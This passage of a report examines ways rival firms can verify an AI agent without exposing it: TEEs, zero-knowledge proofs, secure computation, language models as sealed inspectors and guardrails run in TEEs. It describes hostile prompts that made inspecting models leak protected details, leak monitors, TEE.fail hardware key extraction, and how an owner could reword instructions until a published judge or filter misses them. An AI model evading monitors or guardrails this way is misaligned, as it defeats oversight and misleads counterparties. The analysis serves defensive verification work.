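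The second half of that claim depends partly on trusting Google, which owned both the cloud and the model. Trask and colleagues explain that rewriting all of Gemini's software to use only approved open-source operations would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the statement about what was running, and outsiders could not fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint.

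A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them. In this test, the cloud provider, Google, was one of the two parties with something to gain. AVERI had little reason to suspect Google of stealing its questions, but Alder should not accept a machine that Birch owns, running code that only Birch has read.

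AVERI's staff also decrypted and graded Gemini's answers, so they saw what any customer with black-box access would see, not just a score. That was fine for an evaluator with no model of its own. But a rival might use the answers for distillation, so the developer being inspected would want the TEE to do the grading.

The test ran on a single H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters. They cite earlier Nvidia measurements that showed a slowdown of less than 5%, and they see the time people spend on legal agreements and reading code as the main obstacle. A company that changes its agent every week would have to repeat that work, unless both sides approved the test program once and reused it.

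Commercial services are further along. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that could inform voluntary standards.

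### Proving a result without sealed hardware

If Alder distrusts every machine that Birch can touch, Birch could use a zero-knowledge proof instead. Birch first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from its agent's weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but Birch can't later find different weights that match it. Alder then sends its staged swaps. Birch runs the agent on its own computers and produces a proof that the committed weights produce the reported score. Alder can check the proof without seeing the weights or the agent's individual replies.

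Birch has to commit to a model before it sees the swaps, or it could train a model to pass them and commit to that one. Without a trusted execution environment (TEE) to keep the swaps secret, Birch has to read them to run them, so Alder can use them only once.

Alder can check the proof without repeating the calculation because, when both are written as polynomials, a wrong calculation differs from the right one almost everywhere. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if Alder compares them at a point picked at random from a billion, it will miss the difference at most one time in a billion. Proof systems turn the whole run of a model into more complicated curves and compare those in the same way, while the commitment hides the numbers.

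Producing the proof is slow. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, Alder's 1,000 swaps would take Birch more than ten days. Trask and colleagues say the leading models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one proof for a one-trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. Newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be much faster to compete with a TEE that slows a model by 1%.

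Secure multi-party computation has the same difficulty. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites one system that takes about five minutes to produce each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. This is far slower than the 12 seconds per example in Rajore and colleagues' test, so speed depends heavily on the method and the hardware.

Proofs are more practical for small programs. If Birch used a short rule to decide whether to cancel a booking, proving that the rule had produced a given decision would take a fraction of the time needed to prove the same thing about a language model. Hostile states might also accept slow proofs for a few important facts, because neither would have to trust the other's chips.

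### A language model as the neutral inspector

A fixed test program can count broken promises, but it can't read Birch's instructions to its agent and judge whether a vague clause would give the agent an excuse to cancel. A human expert could, but would remember Birch's prices afterwards. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving the job to a language model that cannot remember anything.

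In a trusted capable model environment, the parties agree on the model, its prompt, what each may submit and what the model may answer. In a simple example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each submits a number, and the model may reply only "first" or "second". Alder and Birch could submit their agents' instructions, ask the model whether either set conflicts with the van contract, and allow it to answer only "yes" or "no".

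The environment has to erase everything after each use and let nothing out except the agreed answer. The model has to be good enough at the task, and the parties have to be able to verify that the right model and prompt are in use. Shumailov and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, thought in January 2025 that engineers could meet each of these requirements only in part. A cryptographic method comes with a mathematical proof that it gives the right answer and leaks nothing, whereas confidence in a language model rests on experience with it. But cryptographers need an exact formula, and nobody has one for deciding whether a clause is an excuse.

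In 2026, Duddu and He built a version of this idea called a trusted model environment. One party submits a document containing sensitive details, and others ask questions about it. Putting the model in a TEE was not enough to protect those details, because the model itself could reveal them. When the questioners used hostile prompts, two of the three models tested revealed protected details every time, and the third did so in 57% of cases.

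To prevent this, the researchers trained the models to resist such prompts and added a monitor, a second language model that checks each answer for leaks before release. If it finds one, the system rewrites the answer. Word-for-word leaks under hostile prompts then fell to about 1%. Indirect questions, such as those asking the model to describe or spell out the details, still worked up to 5% of the time.

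| Step | Time or extra cost |
|---|---|
| The model answers a question | 1.9 to 3.2 seconds |
| The monitor checks the answer | 8.6 seconds |
| The system rewrites an answer that the monitor has flagged | 29.4 seconds |
| The hardware signs statements about what ran | Less than 0.2% |

Signing took almost no time, while the check for leaks took several times longer than generating the answer. A minute's delay could matter to agents that trade every few seconds, though it would not matter to two carriers who negotiate once a season. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

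There are two reasons to be cautious about the low leak rates. First, the same model, Qwen3-8B, both monitored the answers and judged whether they had leaked something indirectly, so it could miss the same leaks in both roles. Second, the protected details were names, places, dates and contact information that a standard tool had found in public texts. A reservation price might be as easy to protect as a date, but a negotiating strategy has no fixed wording to search for, and an inspector could reveal it with a single well-chosen remark. Limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" would protect Birch better than any monitor.

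### Who vouches for the inspecting model

The hardware can sign a statement about which model carried out the inspection, but someone still has to establish that the model is competent and fair. Shumailov and colleagues assume someone has already vetted the model for hidden flaws. They note that there is no standard for who should run it, and suggest a neutral host.

Neither rival would accept a judge that the other had trained. Qwen3-8B comes from Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of copying Claude, so Anthropic would be unlikely to let that model decide what leaves the sealed environment. Alibaba would likewise object to Claude. A model from a third developer that competes with neither company might be acceptable.

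The judge's weights must also be public for both sides to check it fully. But Birch could then download the judge and reword its instructions thousands of times until the judge overlooked the excuse to cancel, much as the Go adversaries trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. Shumailov and colleagues recognise this danger and say an open model may not be the better choice.

One remedy would be to pick the judge at random from three models after Birch has submitted its file. If Birch's wording fooled only one of the three, the inspection would still catch the clause two times in three, which is more than the 50% that the van swap requires. This works only if wording that fools one model usually fails on the others, and the Go experiments gave mixed evidence on that.

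### Ways to break the seal

A TEE encrypts its memory, but an observer may still learn something from how long a task takes, how much power it uses or which parts of memory it reads. Security researchers call these side channels. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 140 works on TEEs and similar systems, many of which describe side-channel attacks.

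Language models have their own side channel, response time, because longer answers take longer to produce. If two companies asked a model which customers they shared, an observer could estimate how many there were from the delay. Duddu and He prevent this by making the model produce the same number of tokens every time and discarding the surplus. Their guarantees don't cover attacks on the TEE itself.

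Physical attacks are a greater concern for rivals, because one of them may own the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with access to a server attaches a device to its memory. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs, in some cases including the keys that sign statements about what is running. They also showed that such keys could undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A carrier with a stolen signing key could read everything and still certify that the inspection took place in a sealed environment. Intel and AMD say that their TEEs are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind.

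Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails if a chip's built-in secrets leak. Their test used an Intel TEE with an Nvidia chip. This doesn't mean anyone attacked it, and Google's data centres strictly control who can reach a server, although Google itself runs those controls.

The carriers could keep the machine in a neutral data centre, under cameras and with seals on the case. They would then need a custodian to guard the room, but the custodian would never handle the agent. Shumailov and colleagues add that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips do not protect data in their own memory the way an ordinary processor's TEE does, and that operators may have to switch the chips off and on to clear their memory.

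Everyone who uses a TEE also has to trust its manufacturer, which certifies each chip's key and writes low-level software that nobody else can inspect. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. A Chinese developer would probably not rely on an American company's certification to protect its best model, and an American developer would feel the same about a Chinese company's.

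Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose an American and a Chinese chip each have a 5% chance of being compromised, independently. Both would have to be compromised to give the same false result, and the chance of that is 0.25%. But the model would leak if either chip were compromised, and the chance of that is 9.75%. States could avoid the extra risk by using more than one maker's TEE only to check facts that would do little harm if leaked, such as the size of a training run.

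### Knowing what ran and knowing what it will do

Even with a perfect seal, Alder would learn only which agent passed which test. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a result can leave unknown. A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's messages and blocks those that break a rule. An owner can easily claim to use one and then switch it off. In the paper's system, a published guardrail runs in a TEE together with the owner's private agent, and a customer can ask for a signed statement that the guardrail checked a reply.

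In simulated attacks, the researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and checking the signatures caught every change. Producing a reply or running the guardrail took 25% to 38% longer inside a TEE than outside one. The machine cost about 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the TEE needed more memory.

The guardrails were much less reliable. On a public set of chat messages, Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of its alarms were false. A filter that caught 54% of planned defections would just meet the threshold for the van swap, but only if Birch did not try to evade it. Birch could practise on a published filter until it found wording that got through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety. They add that an agent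 able to run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail, and suggest limiting the private part to written instructions.

A narrower guardrail would suit the carriers better. It could block any cancellation of the February booking that Alder had not approved, without judging whether Birch's agent is honest. If bookings went through a form with a fixed field for cancellations, a few lines of code that both carriers could read could enforce the rule. The signed statement would then cover the conduct that Alder cares about, whatever the agent was planning, though Birch's managers could still cancel by telephone.

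| Arrangement | What it proves | What it reveals | Whom the parties must trust | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow with a test by the custodian | The deposited model got a certain score | Everything to the custodian, the score to the rival | The custodian, and its government | Routine for source code; rare for AI models |
| Secure multi-party computation | The two parties' secret inputs led to a certain result | The result and the model's architecture | The mathematics, and in faster versions each other's honesty in following the procedure | Works with 7 billion parameters, but slowly |
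| Test in a TEE | An agreed program ran on a particular model and test | The agreed result | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the machine | Pilots with a commercial model in 2026 |
| Test in a TEE, then live use in a TEE | Each reply comes from the model that passed | The result, and the replies to whoever is negotiating | The same as for a test in a TEE | Research prototype with 8 billion parameters |
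| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights led to a certain result | The result to the rival, and the test questions to the model's owner | The mathematics, and the software that implements it | Works with 13 billion parameters, at minutes per run |
| Language model as inspector | A particular model gave a certain judgement | The judgement, plus any leaks in its wording | The chip maker, and whoever vetted the inspecting model | Research prototypes with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
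| Guardrail in a TEE | A published filter checked each reply | The filter's code and the replies | The chip maker or cloud provider, and the quality of the filter | Working demonstration with a chat agent |
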